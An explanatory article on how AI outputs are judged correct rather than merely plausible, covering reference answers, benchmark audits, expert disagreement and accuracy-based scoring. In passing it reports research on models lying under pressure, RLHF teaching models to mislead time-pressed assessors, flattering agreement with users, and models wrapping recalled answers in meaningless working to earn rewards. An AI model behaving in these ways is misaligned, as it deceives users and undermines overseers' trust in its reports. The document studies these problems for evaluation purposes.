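# Standards for Judging AI Outputs as Correct Rather Than Merely Plausible

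## What is the difference between a correct output and a plausible one?

An AI output is correct if it meets the task's specification, whether or not anyone can tell that it does. It is plausible if it appears correct to a given assessor with limited time, knowledge and equipment. The output may come from a language model, which is a program that produces text in response to text, or from an agent, which is a language model connected to tools. People use language models to get answers, summaries, computer code and mathematical proofs, and use agents for longer jobs, such as fixing a fault in a large piece of software. In each case, a person or an automatic check has to accept or reject the result. The assessor can see directly whether the output is plausible but usually has to infer from this whether it is correct, and most of the difficulty in judging AI outputs starts with that inference.

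### Correctness needs a specification, plausibility needs an assessor

A specification states what an output must do or say to count as correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* treats correctness as a relation between a specification and the thing built to meet it. If the two disagree, the builder has to change the thing. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) puts the same idea in terms of sets, where a specification picks out an acceptable set S* from all candidate outputs, and an output x is correct when it belongs to S*. This set often has many members. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, cite a study of 177 patches (changes meant to repair a faulty program) that reviewers judged correct, 45 of which differed in their code from the developers' own fixes.

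A specification can also misstate what people wanted. The encyclopedia gives the example of a phone app meant to stop annoying calls from call centres. Its specification might require a blacklist of known numbers, updated every few days. A program could meet that specification perfectly and still let through a call centre that changed its number this morning. For specifications in a formal language, *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a formula as sound if the user intended every behaviour it admits, and complete if it admits every behaviour the user intended. A correct formalisation must be both, but no program can check this automatically, because only the user knows what they intended. Calling an output correct therefore always means that it meets a stated specification, which may itself be wrong.

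Whether an output is plausible depends on who or what assesses it. Researchers on software repair use the word narrowly and call a patch plausible if it passes a particular set of tests. Wu and colleagues contrast this with correctness, which requires the intended behaviour across the program's whole operating domain. A patch can be plausible under one set of tests and fail a broader one. The wider sense used here also covers human assessors, for whom the time needed to check an output matters a great deal. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, points out that anyone can reject a book summary that is gibberish, but checking a coherent one may mean reading the book.

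If all birthdays are equally likely, the probability that at least two people in a room of 23 share a birthday is about 51%. A reader with one minute and no training in probability would find that answer implausible, but would find the incorrect answer of 6% (roughly 23 divided by 365) plausible. An answer of 130% is neither correct nor plausible to that reader. The same answer of 51% becomes plausible once the reader has the formula and a calculator.

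### Quality, honesty, faithfulness and sound reasoning

An output can contain a false statement and still be rated highly, yet people often treat ratings of overall quality as evidence of correctness. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of paid online workers mark whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error, and a different group rate the same outputs from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The models in that experiment are now old, but the explanation applies generally. Overall quality also includes relevance, tone and format, which are easier to notice than a wrong date. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) lists similar later findings, including a preference for responses that agree with the user.

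Honesty is the match between what a model states and what it believes. The word "belief" is contested when applied to a machine, but *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the answer a model gives consistently when it isn't under pressure to say otherwise. The benchmark then applies pressure, for instance by asking for a press statement that would read better with a false figure in it. A statement counts as a lie if it differs from the model's belief and the model says it to make a reader believe it. A false belief counts as an inaccuracy. An honest model can therefore be wrong, and a lying model with a false belief can state the truth by accident. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computing used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*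 (2025), honesty has no operational definition when researchers cannot tell what a model takes to be true. Correctness can still be judged in those cases by comparing the statement with the facts.

Faithfulness is agreement with a source that the user supplies. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. The user asks where the games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. The answer is true but unfaithful to the document. *HalluLens* classes it as a hallucination, which it defines as output inconsistent with the input or with the training data. The answer is also incorrect by the definition of correctness above, because the user asked about the document. If the user had asked only where the games took place, Paris would have been correct, and Mars would have been faithful but false. Summaries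 and translations usually need to be faithful, and if the specification does not state this, two assessors may reach opposite verdicts on the same text.

A right final answer can also come from wrong reasoning. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* with the fraction 16/64. Striking out the two sixes leaves 1/4, which happens to be right, but the same trick turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong. Other patterns they found include inferring a rule from a few cases, relying on an unproved assumption that happens to hold, and the "miracle step", where the correct expression appears after working that does not lead to it.

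How often correct answers come with faulty reasoning depends on what counts as faulty. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that of 117 correct final answers to olympiad-style problems, human reviewers found sound reasoning behind 49.6%. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 written solutions that had a correct answer and at least one reasoning error, and found only two in which the argument for the answer failed. In the other 22, the model had repaired the error, the error was in a side remark, or it made no difference to what the question asked. An error in the working is therefore weak evidence that the argument is bad. Whether a bad argument makes the output incorrect depends on the specification. It does if the task was to prove something, but not if the task was only to give a number and the number is correct.

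### Correctness, approval and reward

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), a study of how training for approval affects human judgement, distinguishes three quantities that are easily confused. True correctness is whether the output does what the task requires. Human approval is whether an assessor, usually one short of time, accepts it. The training reward is the number that training tries to increase, and it is often an automatic imitation of human approval because asking people about every output would cost too much. As the reward rises, approval and correctness may both rise, only approval may rise, or neither may.

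Two error rates measure how often approval differs from correctness. The false positive rate is the share of incorrect outputs that an assessor or check accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. Automated checks can produce false negatives just as human assessors can. *Decided or Open?* (2026) describes how a broken build or an unreliable test can cause a correct patch to be recorded as a failure.

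Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, 60 of them correct, and an assessor accepts 90% of the correct outputs and 40% of the incorrect ones. The assessor then accepts 54 correct outputs and 16 incorrect ones, an approval rate of 70%. If the model's wrong answers become more convincing and the assessor accepts 65% of them, the number of incorrect outputs accepted rises to 26 and the approval rate to 80%, although the model is correct no more often than before. The last row of the table shows a model that reaches the same approval rate by being correct 80 times, without more convincing wrong answers.

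| Case | Correct outputs | Correct and accepted | Incorrect and accepted | Approval rate | Share of accepted outputs that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 60 | 54 | 16 | 70% | 77% |
| Wrong answers more convincing | 60 | 54 | 26 | 80% | 68% |
| More answers correct | 80 | 72 | 8 | 80% | 90% |

The approval rate alone does not distinguish the last two rows, even though about a third of the accepted outputs are wrong in one and a tenth in the other.

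The general rule, with c for the share of outputs that are correct, FN for the false negative rate and FP for the false positive rate, is:

approval = c × (1 − FN) + (1 − c) × FP

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive an equivalent equation for AI models that grade other models, and the arithmetic is the same for any assessor. It can also run backwards, as long as the assessor accepts correct outputs more often than incorrect ones:

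c = (approval − FP) / (1 − FN − FP)

With the original error rates, an approval rate of 80% means that (0.8 − 0.4) / 0.5, or 80%, of outputs are correct. With the new false positive rate, the result is (0.8 − 0.65) / 0.25, or 60%. The correction therefore works only with error rates measured on the outputs being judged. Measuring them requires a sample of outputs already known to be correct or incorrect. Lee and colleagues treat human labels as the truth, so any mistake that the labellers regularly make biases the corrected figure.

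Approval can move in the opposite direction from correctness. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) analyses how an AI judge compares two versions of a product. If the judge is equally accurate on both versions, the measured difference is too small but has the right sign. If its accuracy differs between them, the measured difference can have the wrong sign. In the example above, a new version with 55 correct outputs and the more convincing wrong answers would raise the approval rate from 70% to about 79%, while being correct less often.

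### How models are trained

Training usually begins with pretraining, in which developers gather a very large body of text, much of it from the public web, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. Over many repetitions, the model learns grammar, style and many facts, since facts help with prediction. But the objective measures likeness to the training text, so a popular misconception is a good prediction wherever people often write it down, and a fluent continuation may be correct or incorrect.

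Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, then adjusts the model towards outputs that people rate highly. Developers typically show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to give the preferred response a higher score. The language model then writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The score is a prediction of human approval, so the reward model is unlikely to penalise a type of error that raters missed, and it will probably favour a confident tone if they liked one.

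Training on verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with an automatic check. Developers choose problems that have such a check, such as mathematics questions with recorded answers or programming tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, the check marks each attempt as passed or failed, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. If the check covers only the final answer, persuasive prose does not increase the reward. But Mang and colleagues observe that a reward based only on the final answer is the same however the model reaches it, so a model that recalls an answer and surrounds it with meaningless working is rewarded as much as one that derives it.

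### What an output can be judged against

A standard is whatever somebody judges an output against. These are the main kinds:

- A reference answer is one that somebody recorded in advance as correct, for comparison with the output.
- A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones.
- A proof checker is a program that verifies whether each step of a formal proof follows from the rules of a logic.
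- A measured outcome is a result of using the output, such as the energy that a new work schedule saves.
- A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, by which a person or a model grades the output.
- A human assessor examines the output, and perhaps tries it out, before giving a verdict.
- A model judge is an AI model that grades the outputs of AI models.
- A comparison ranks two outputs against each other and leaves open whether either is correct.

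## How are answers checked against a reference, and how often is the reference wrong?

Checking an output against a reference answer replaces the question of whether the output is correct with the easier question of whether it matches an answer already on record. Once someone has worked out the reference answer, a program can grade any number of outputs without understanding the subject. The comparison can reject a correct output because of its wording, or accept an incorrect one because it looks similar to the reference. The reference can also be wrong, in which case even a flawless comparison rejects correct outputs.

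### Comparing short answers

Exact matching accepts an output only if it is identical to the reference, character for character. This works for multiple-choice questions, but with free text it rejects correct answers, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". Developers therefore usually test for equivalence. *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026) describes a matcher for mathematical answers that first removes differences in spacing, thousands separators, degree marks and ways of typing fractions. It then generates variants of each answer, for instance with the terms of a sum reordered or the unit written in another form, and accepts the output if the two sets of variants overlap. If they do not, it compares the answers as numbers and allows a difference of up to 0.000001.

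The tolerance can decide whether an answer is marked correct. For some benchmarks, the same work also used a matcher that allows a relative error of 2%. If the reference were π, the strict tolerance would reject 3.1416 and the loose one would accept 3.2. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, writes an acceptable range into each numerical reference instead of applying a single rule. For a question about how many UN Volunteers served worldwide in 2019, the reference is 8,282. The older rule required a match to the last significant figure, so 8,333 was incorrect. The new reference accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, which includes 8,333.

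*AA-Omniscience* (2025), another test of factual recall, adds a grade for imprecise answers. In one example, the model must give the heating value of a type of coke to one decimal place, in million Btu per short ton. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. Declining to answer gets a separate label.

For names, dates and paraphrases, developers often use a language model to compare the output with the reference, which adds the grader's errors to those in the reference. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) instructs the grader to accept equivalent names, spellings, dates and number formats, as well as extra details that do not change the answer. The grader must reject an output that offers several candidates without choosing one. Otherwise, a model could pass by listing every possible answer.

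### Grades between right and wrong

Grading answers only as correct or incorrect hides large differences between them. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (Yotkova, Kastreva and colleagues, 2026) defines eight classes for answers to open questions. The table applies them to the request "Name three cities in Europe", with "Paris, Rome, Madrid" as the reference answer.

| Class, from best to worst | Example |
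|---|---|
| Exact | Paris, Rome, Madrid |
| Equivalent | The three cities are Madrid, Paris and Rome |
| Alternative-correct | Oslo, Vienna, Lisbon |
| Overinclusive-valid | Paris, Rome and Madrid, all of them capitals |
| Partial | Paris and Rome |
| Overinclusive-invalid | Paris, Rome, Madrid and Cairo |
| Invalid | Europe has many old cities |
| Contradictory | Europe has only two cities |

The first three classes rank about equally. The researchers had people label about 1,000 answers from each of three models, all now old, to see how often real answers fall into each class. Of the answers from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, 827 fell into the top four classes, but only 111 of those repeated the reference word for word, so exact matching would have rejected the other 716.

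Their counts also show how much the scores depend on whether partial answers are accepted. If only the top four classes count as correct, GPT-4o scores 83% and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scores 53%. Counting partial answers as well raises the scores to 86% and 78%, which narrows the gap from 30 points to 8, because Gemini gave 251 partial answers and GPT-4o only 37.

Automatic measures of similarity do poorly at this ranking. Yotkova and colleagues took pairs of answers from different classes and checked whether each measure gave the better answer a higher score. BLEU, an older measure that counts shared words and phrases, succeeded in 52% of pairs, when guessing would succeed in 50%. Their own measure, CAP, reached 78%. It first turns the question and each answer into a statement. A language model trained to recognise entailment then estimates the probability that one statement follows from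 the other, contradicts it or does neither. CAP combines both directions:

CAP = 0.85 × D(reference → output) + 0.15 × D(output → reference)

where D is the probability that the second statement follows from the first, plus 0.3 times the probability that it neither follows nor conflicts.

CAP still tends to give partial answers high scores and correct alternatives low ones, because it favours answers that follow from the reference. For example, "Paris and Rome are cities in Europe" follows from the reference, but "Oslo, Vienna and Lisbon are cities in Europe" does not. CAP ranked a correct answer with valid extra detail above a partial answer in only 16% of pairs. Any measure that compares an output with one of many acceptable answers will have trouble scoring the others correctly, unless it also draws on the knowledge needed to identify them.

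Yotkova and colleagues rank a partial answer above a complete one with a false addition, but they acknowledge that this order of classes is also a choice. In a list of a patient's allergies, for example, a missing entry could be more dangerous than an extra one.

### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A report of several pages rarely has a single reference answer, so evaluators usually split the text into separate claims and check each against a source. Min and colleagues introduced this kind of scoring in 2023 with FActScore. Yotkova and colleagues describe it as breaking a long text into atomic facts and verifying each independently. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" contains three such facts: her birthplace, her birth year and the number of prizes she won. If a biography makes 20 such claims and the source supports 17, its factual precision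 is 85%. Precision doesn't measure omissions, so a biography with only two claims, both true, scores 100%.

In 2024 Wei and colleagues published SAFE, which checks responses against web search results. According to *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), SAFE splits a response into atomic facts, sends a series of Google queries about each one and judges it from the search result snippets. Later tools changed parts of this procedure. VeriScore leaves out unverifiable statements, such as opinions, and FIRE decides after each search whether to give a verdict or search again.

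Splitting a sentence into separate claims can lose part of its meaning. "Sales fell because the factory closed" yields two claims, that sales fell and that the factory closed, and both may be true even if the closure had no effect on sales. Huang and colleagues judge whole sentences instead, mainly because programs make mistakes when they extract claims. They count a sentence as unsupported if any part of it lacks support.

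They compared several checkers, all running on GPT-4.1, on 621 claims from 15 deep research reports, which are long documents that an AI agent compiles from many sources. SAFE gave the right verdict on 56% of the claims. It accepted only 41% of the supported ones, because snippet-based checkers often treat a claim as unsupported when the search finds no matching passage. GPT-Researcher, a general research agent that they turned into a checker, accepted 99% of the supported claims, but its published precision implies that it also accepted more than three quarters of the unsupported ones.

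Huang and colleagues' own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report for context, retrieves and summarises documents, and then looks in each document for answers to detailed questions about the claim. It was 83% accurate and cost an average of $1.16 per claim, or about $350 for a report with 300 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten reduced the cost to $0.21 per claim and the accuracy to 76%.

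Even a perfect checker of this kind establishes only that a source supports the claim. Sources contain mistakes, and some remain in circulation after their publishers have corrected them. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) asked five models 59 questions without giving them any documents. Each question had one answer in a text as first published and another in the official correction. Of the 295 answers, 127 committed to one version, and 57 of those (45%) gave the erroneous one. All five models answered that an EU regulation does not require a certain test on plastics in contact with food. That matches the regulation as first published, but the corrected text makes the test mandatory. A checker that found the uncorrected text would accept the wrong answer, and so would one that relied on agreement between the models.

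### Three audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level academic questions, and three groups have examined how many of its questions and answers are faulty. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, describe it in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions, attracted by a $500,000 prize pool. Human reviewers saw a question only if leading models of the time had failed it. They checked it against the guidelines and suggested improvements, but did not have to verify the full solution. For grading, an AI model compares each output with the reference and is told not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer. These instructions keep the model to its task, but they also make it repeat any mistake in the reference.

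In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for literature research, reported that published research contradicted 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the method as a mix of human review and AI analysis.

The benchmark's makers audited it themselves, recruiting students from leading American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full. Auditors, organisers and the question's author reviewed each apparent error until they agreed. After the first round, the makers removed or revised questions with problems similar to those found. A second round produced an estimated disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public set, though with 200 questions, sampling error alone makes that figure uncertain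 by about 5 percentage points either way. A separate review by several experts found a rate of about 18% for biology, chemistry and health questions.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) conducted a more extensive audit in *HLE-Verified*. Specialists examined the question, answer and written solution for all 2,500 items, and AI models attempted each question repeatedly as an additional check. The team found 668 items sound as they stood, repaired and approved another 1,143, and left 689 unresolved. One faulty reference placed the cause of a complete oculomotor palsy, a paralysis of a nerve that moves the eye, in the wrong part of the brainstem. Another gave a probability as slightly below 1 because of rounding effects in graphics chips, although the question concerned an algorithm for which the probability is exactly 1.

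| Audit | Questions covered | What counts against a question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | Published research contradicts the answer | 29% |
| Benchmark's makers, whole set | Sample of 200 from all subjects | Experts still dispute it after discussion with the author | 15.4% |
| Benchmark's makers, subset | Biology, chemistry and health | Several reviewers, with a chance for the author to reply | About 18% |
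| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Any fault in the question, answer or solution, or too little evidence that it is sound | 1,143 repaired, 689 unresolved |

Much of the difference between 18% and 29% comes from how many reviewers have to object. When the makers recalculated their figure for biology, chemistry and health so that a single dissenting expert was enough, it rose to 25%. They argue that one reviewer can easily miss something, such as a decades-old paper that settles the matter. Some questions also draw on a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search may not find, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are reasonable objections to counting every dissent as an error. But an author who defends a question has an interest in keeping it, so the makers' procedure probably favours the existing answer.

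The figures from Zhai and colleagues are higher mainly because they count more than wrong answers. Only 27% of the items passed unchanged, but not all of the other 73% had wrong answers. The 1,143 repairs include items where only the written solution was faulty, which does not affect a model's score. Zhai and colleagues also required positive evidence that an item was sound, and left it unresolved when they could not find specialists or sources to settle it, as happened with many questions in engineering and the humanities. The 689 unresolved items therefore reflect the limits of the audit as much as the quality of the questions.

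The change in scores gives a better idea of how many repairs mattered. On text-only questions, GPT-5.2 rose from 33% on the original benchmark to 43% on the revised one. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, it rose from 14% to 52%. If all of the gain came from those questions, they make up about 26% of the text-only set (the overall gain of 9.95 points divided by their gain of 38.04 points). The scores of Gemini 3 Pro and two Claude models give the same share. This is an upper bound on the share of wrong reference answers, since some repairs corrected notation or an ambiguous question.

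Correcting this benchmark's references raised the scores of all seven models compared by 8 to 12 points. It broke a tie but otherwise left their ranking unchanged.

### How selecting hard questions collects wrong answers

Benchmark designers often keep only the questions that current models fail, because a question that every model answers correctly does not help compare them. This also selects for questions with wrong reference answers, because a model that answers one correctly is marked wrong, which makes the question look hard.

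Suppose that 50 of 1,000 questions have wrong references and that models answer 90% of the other 950 correctly. If the designers keep only the questions the models appear to get wrong, they keep 95 with correct references and about 50 with wrong ones, which raises the share of wrong references from 5% to about 34%. A model that answers every remaining question correctly will score 95 out of 145, or about 66%, and one that scores much higher must be reproducing wrong reference answers, perhaps because of contamination.

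With b for the share of wrong references at the start and a for the models' accuracy on sound questions, the share afterwards is:

b / (b + (1 − b) × (1 − a))

As models improve, wrong references make up a larger share of the questions the filter keeps. At 50% accuracy, the filter keeps 475 sound questions and the share of wrong references is about 10%. At 98%, it keeps only 19 and the share is 72%. The formula assumes that models never match a wrong reference. If they sometimes make the same mistake as the question's author, the filter removes some of the wrong references and the share is lower.

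*A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* reports a filter of this kind. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, and the models failed about 13,000 questions, which went on to human review. If only 3% of the attempts had a wrong reference answer and all of those passed the filter, they would have made up 16% of the questions reviewed. The paper does not give the real share, and the later reviews should have reduced it.

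The scores in *HLE-Verified* fit this explanation. After the repairs, Grok 4.1 answered 43% of the repaired text-only questions correctly, and its overall result implies a score of about 24% on the rest. For GPT-5.2 the figures are 52% and 40%. The repaired questions were thus easier than the others, as expected if many had passed the filter because their reference was wrong rather than because they were difficult. The gap could also arise because the remaining questions include unresolved ones, some of which probably still have wrong references. Another possible reason is that AI models suggested some of the repairs, so the new answers may favour answers that models tend to give, although specialists made the final decisions.

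### How reliable are specialists' labels?

Most remedies for a faulty reference involve asking an expert. Huang and colleagues tested how well that works for claims in deep research reports. They recruited PhD-level specialists in fields such as control theory, environmental engineering and public health. Each specialist proposed six research questions in an area where they had published a peer-reviewed paper as first author. AI agents wrote a report on each question, and the specialist chose the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers sampled 40 claims from each report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong.

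A quarter of the claims were hidden tests whose answers the researchers already knew. For most of these, they had planted an error in a real sentence from a report. The errors were of kinds that models make, such as an invented reference, a reversal of cause and effect, or a conclusion that goes beyond the evidence. The other tests were narrow factual claims the researchers had checked against the cited source. The specialists knew that there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them.

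The specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. This rate does not generalize to other claims, because 120 of the 143 hidden claims in the final test set contained planted errors. Somebody who rejected every claim would have scored 84%. The result is still poor. The specialists made 56 mistakes and only 23 of the claims were true, so they failed to reject at least 33 planted errors, a false positive rate of at least 27% in their own fields.

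Huang and colleagues concluded that a benchmark of this kind should not have fixed labels. Their alternative, which they call audit-then-score, works as follows:

1. Specialists label each claim and record their reasons. This is the first version of the benchmark.
2. An AI agent, the challenger, labels the same claims. Where it disagrees with the benchmark, it submits its own label and evidence.
3. An auditor, either a specialist or a trusted agent, compares the two sets of reasons and accepts the challenge if the new evidence is stronger.
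4. The accepted changes go into a new version of the benchmark.
5. The researchers score the challenger against the new version.

In the experiment, specialists audited three successively stronger agents, and accuracy on the hidden claims rose from 60.8% to 80.4%, then to 85.3% and finally to 90.9%. Some of that rise may have come from the specialists spending more time on the reports and becoming familiar with them. But the published breakdown, whose totals match the first audit, shows that the agent's evidence mattered. When the agent was right and the specialist had been wrong, the specialist switched to the right answer on 32 of 40 claims. When the agent was wrong and the specialist had been right, the specialist switched to the wrong answer on only 4 of 23. On another 16 claims, both were wrong and the error remained.

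### Do revisable labels drift towards the models that challenge them?

Audit-then-score favors the challenger, because the researchers score the challenger after its successful challenges have changed the labels. Suppose a challenger disagrees with 20 of 100 labels and the auditor accepts 8 of its challenges. Its score rises from 80% to 88%. If 2 of the 8 changes were mistakes, the challenger gains 2 points it did not earn, and a rival that had those 2 claims right loses 2 points.

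The procedure also misses errors that the challenger shares with the benchmark, because the auditor sees only their disagreements. Over many rounds, only labels that conflict with the challengers' habits get repeated scrutiny.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates can tune the labels to a challenger's style of reasoning or searching. They start an audit only if a new agent does better on the hidden claims than the current benchmark, and they plan a fresh expert review whenever changes exceed 5% of the labels, or about 47 of 944. The hidden claims are a useful safeguard because challenges cannot change their answers. But most of them contain a planted error, so they are much better at revealing when the benchmark has started to accept false claims than when it rejects true ones. When Huang and colleagues also tried requiring a human and an AI auditor to agree on each change,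 accuracy rose slightly in one round and fell slightly in the next.

Drift may have affected Huang and colleagues' own comparison of checkers. A version of DeepFact-Eval was the challenger in two of the three audits, and DeepFact-Eval then scored 83% on the resulting labels, far ahead of tools that could not contest any. Its results on other benchmarks suggest that drift does not explain most of the lead. It agreed with 84.6% of the labels in SciFact, an older set of scientific claims that it did not help create. After auditing the disagreements, Huang and colleagues put its true accuracy at 94.7%, but that audit could only raise the score because it left out the cases in which DeepFact-Eval and the label agreed.

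None of these figures measures drift directly. A better test would have new specialists judge samples of both the changed and the unchanged claims, without seeing the label or either side's reasons.

### What a score means when experts disagree

Some questions have no reference answer that all experts would accept. In medicine, a common solution is to ask several doctors and record the majority view. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how this limits the scores anyone can reach. It compares another expert's judgement to the toss of a biased coin. If three of five doctors see a disease on an X-ray, another doctor with similar training has about a 60% chance of agreeing with them. Across many cases, an expert's expected accuracy equals the average share of experts who chose the majority label.

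If 100 cases each divide experts 60 to 40, another expert has about a 1 in 60,000 chance of scoring at least 80% against the reference. If nine in ten experts agree on every case, the chance is 99%. When experts divide evenly on a yes-or-no question, an expert does no better than guessing. A low score can therefore come from disagreement among the people who set the standard, and a model that matches the experts' score may do no better than guessing on the contested cases.

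Elangovan and colleagues tested this with 500 chest X-rays. They used the majority view of five radiologists as the reference and compared three other radiologists with several AI models. One task was to say whether the image showed a support device, such as a tube or a pacemaker. On the 345 images where all five radiologists agreed, the other three averaged 98% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 72%. On the 50 images where the five split three to two, the other three averaged 67% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 62%. A test made up only of these contested images would have hidden most of the gap between the model and the radiologists.

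For an enlarged heart, the radiologists led Gemini 3 Pro by only 0.68 to 0.66 over all 500 images on the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number. On the 162 images where the five radiologists agreed, the scores were 0.70 and 0.35. But only about six of those images showed the condition, so a few different verdicts would change the result considerably.

Disagreement can also distort comparisons between models. The older Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared better than Gemini 3 Pro on the most contested images, but Gemini 3 Pro did better on the images with full agreement. Elangovan and colleagues recommend reporting scores separately for each level of agreement when experts themselves do not score highly. For yes-or-no questions, they advise against judging a model by its overall score alone if that score is below 80%.

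Sorting cases by how much radiologists agree does not establish which answers are correct. Radiologists with the same training may share a mistake, and a model that avoids it will then lose points on the cases that look most certain. A biopsy or the later course of the illness could show who was right, but without such evidence the score measures only agreement with radiologists.

To sort cases by how much experts agree, researchers need several independent opinions on each one. A single label does not imply full agreement, because nobody knows whether a second expert would have agreed. Elangovan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to cases where two doctors disagree and a third decides. The third doctor's verdict is one more opinion, and a different doctor might have decided the other way.

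## Does scoring by accuracy reward plausible guesses?

Even with perfect reference answers, a benchmark needs a scoring rule. The usual rule is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, which gives "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this rewards models for guessing. They revised the argument and added experiments in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI. The group argues that pretraining produces hallucinations, or plausible falsehoods, even when the training text contains no errors. They argue that accuracy scores then discourage developers from removing them.

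### Why pretraining produces errors

The argument starts with a finite set of plausible texts, divided into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Imagine a test in which half of the items are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training data, and half are errors picked at random. For each item, the question is whether the text is valid. Any language model can serve as the test-taker. Its answer counts as yes if it gives the text a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as no otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that:

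error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

- The error rate is the probability that a text the model generates is an error.
- The misclassification rate is the share of test items on which the yes-or-no answer is wrong.
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors. It is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- δ measures calibration. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the threshold and the share of the training data that those texts make up.

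Suppose the plausible texts are 365 statements, each giving a different day of the year as a certain person's birthday. One is valid and 364 are errors. A model that was never trained on the birthday gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it classifies every statement as an error. That is right for the errors and wrong for the true date, which makes up half of the test, so the misclassification rate is 50%. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is almost the same as the model's actual error rate of 364/365.

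The factor of 2 appears because errors make up only half of the test. An error above the threshold has a 1/(2|E|) chance of being any given test item, but the model generates it with a probability of more than 1/|E|. Below the threshold, the misclassified texts are valid ones to which the model assigns too little probability. A calibrated model puts as much total probability below the threshold as the training data do. Valid texts can account for at most |V|/|E| of that probability, and errors account for the rest.

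A model that always answers "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound because such a model is badly calibrated. Pretraining tends to keep the calibration error δ small, because a model that gave too much or too little total probability to the texts above the threshold could improve its predictions by rescaling those probabilities. The result therefore applies to models fresh from pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable, since a program that uses a table of known answers and a calculator, and otherwise says "I don't know", would never hallucinate.

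### Facts that appear only once

Some facts follow no pattern, so a model cannot work them out from other facts. For these, the researchers derive a bound from the singleton rate, which is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

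Here |E| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question, and the 2 counts the valid responses, which are the right answer and "I don't know". For birthdays, 2/|E| is 2/364, or about 0.5%. With 100 million training examples, the term with N is about 1.5%. If the singleton rate is 20% and the model is perfectly calibrated, its error rate is therefore at least about 18%.

The singleton rate indicates how much is missing from the data. If 20 of 100 statements about birthdays concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else, the chance that the next statement concerns someone new is about 20%. This estimate goes back to Alan Turing. The model may have memorised all 20 of those birthdays, but the bound concerns people it has not seen, whose birthdays it can only guess.

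Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve this. A model that imitates the text will say "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears there, regardless of which facts the model has failed to learn.

The singleton result does not cover many other errors. Citations of books and articles usually appear in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that models represent such facts poorly. They give a similar explanation for errors in letter counting. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out first, counted reliably.

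### Why accuracy rewards a guess

Developers try to remove these errors after pretraining, but scoring by accuracy gives them little reason to teach a model to decline. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p points on average and declining earns 0. Answering is therefore better whenever p is above zero, even when the model is guessing a birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

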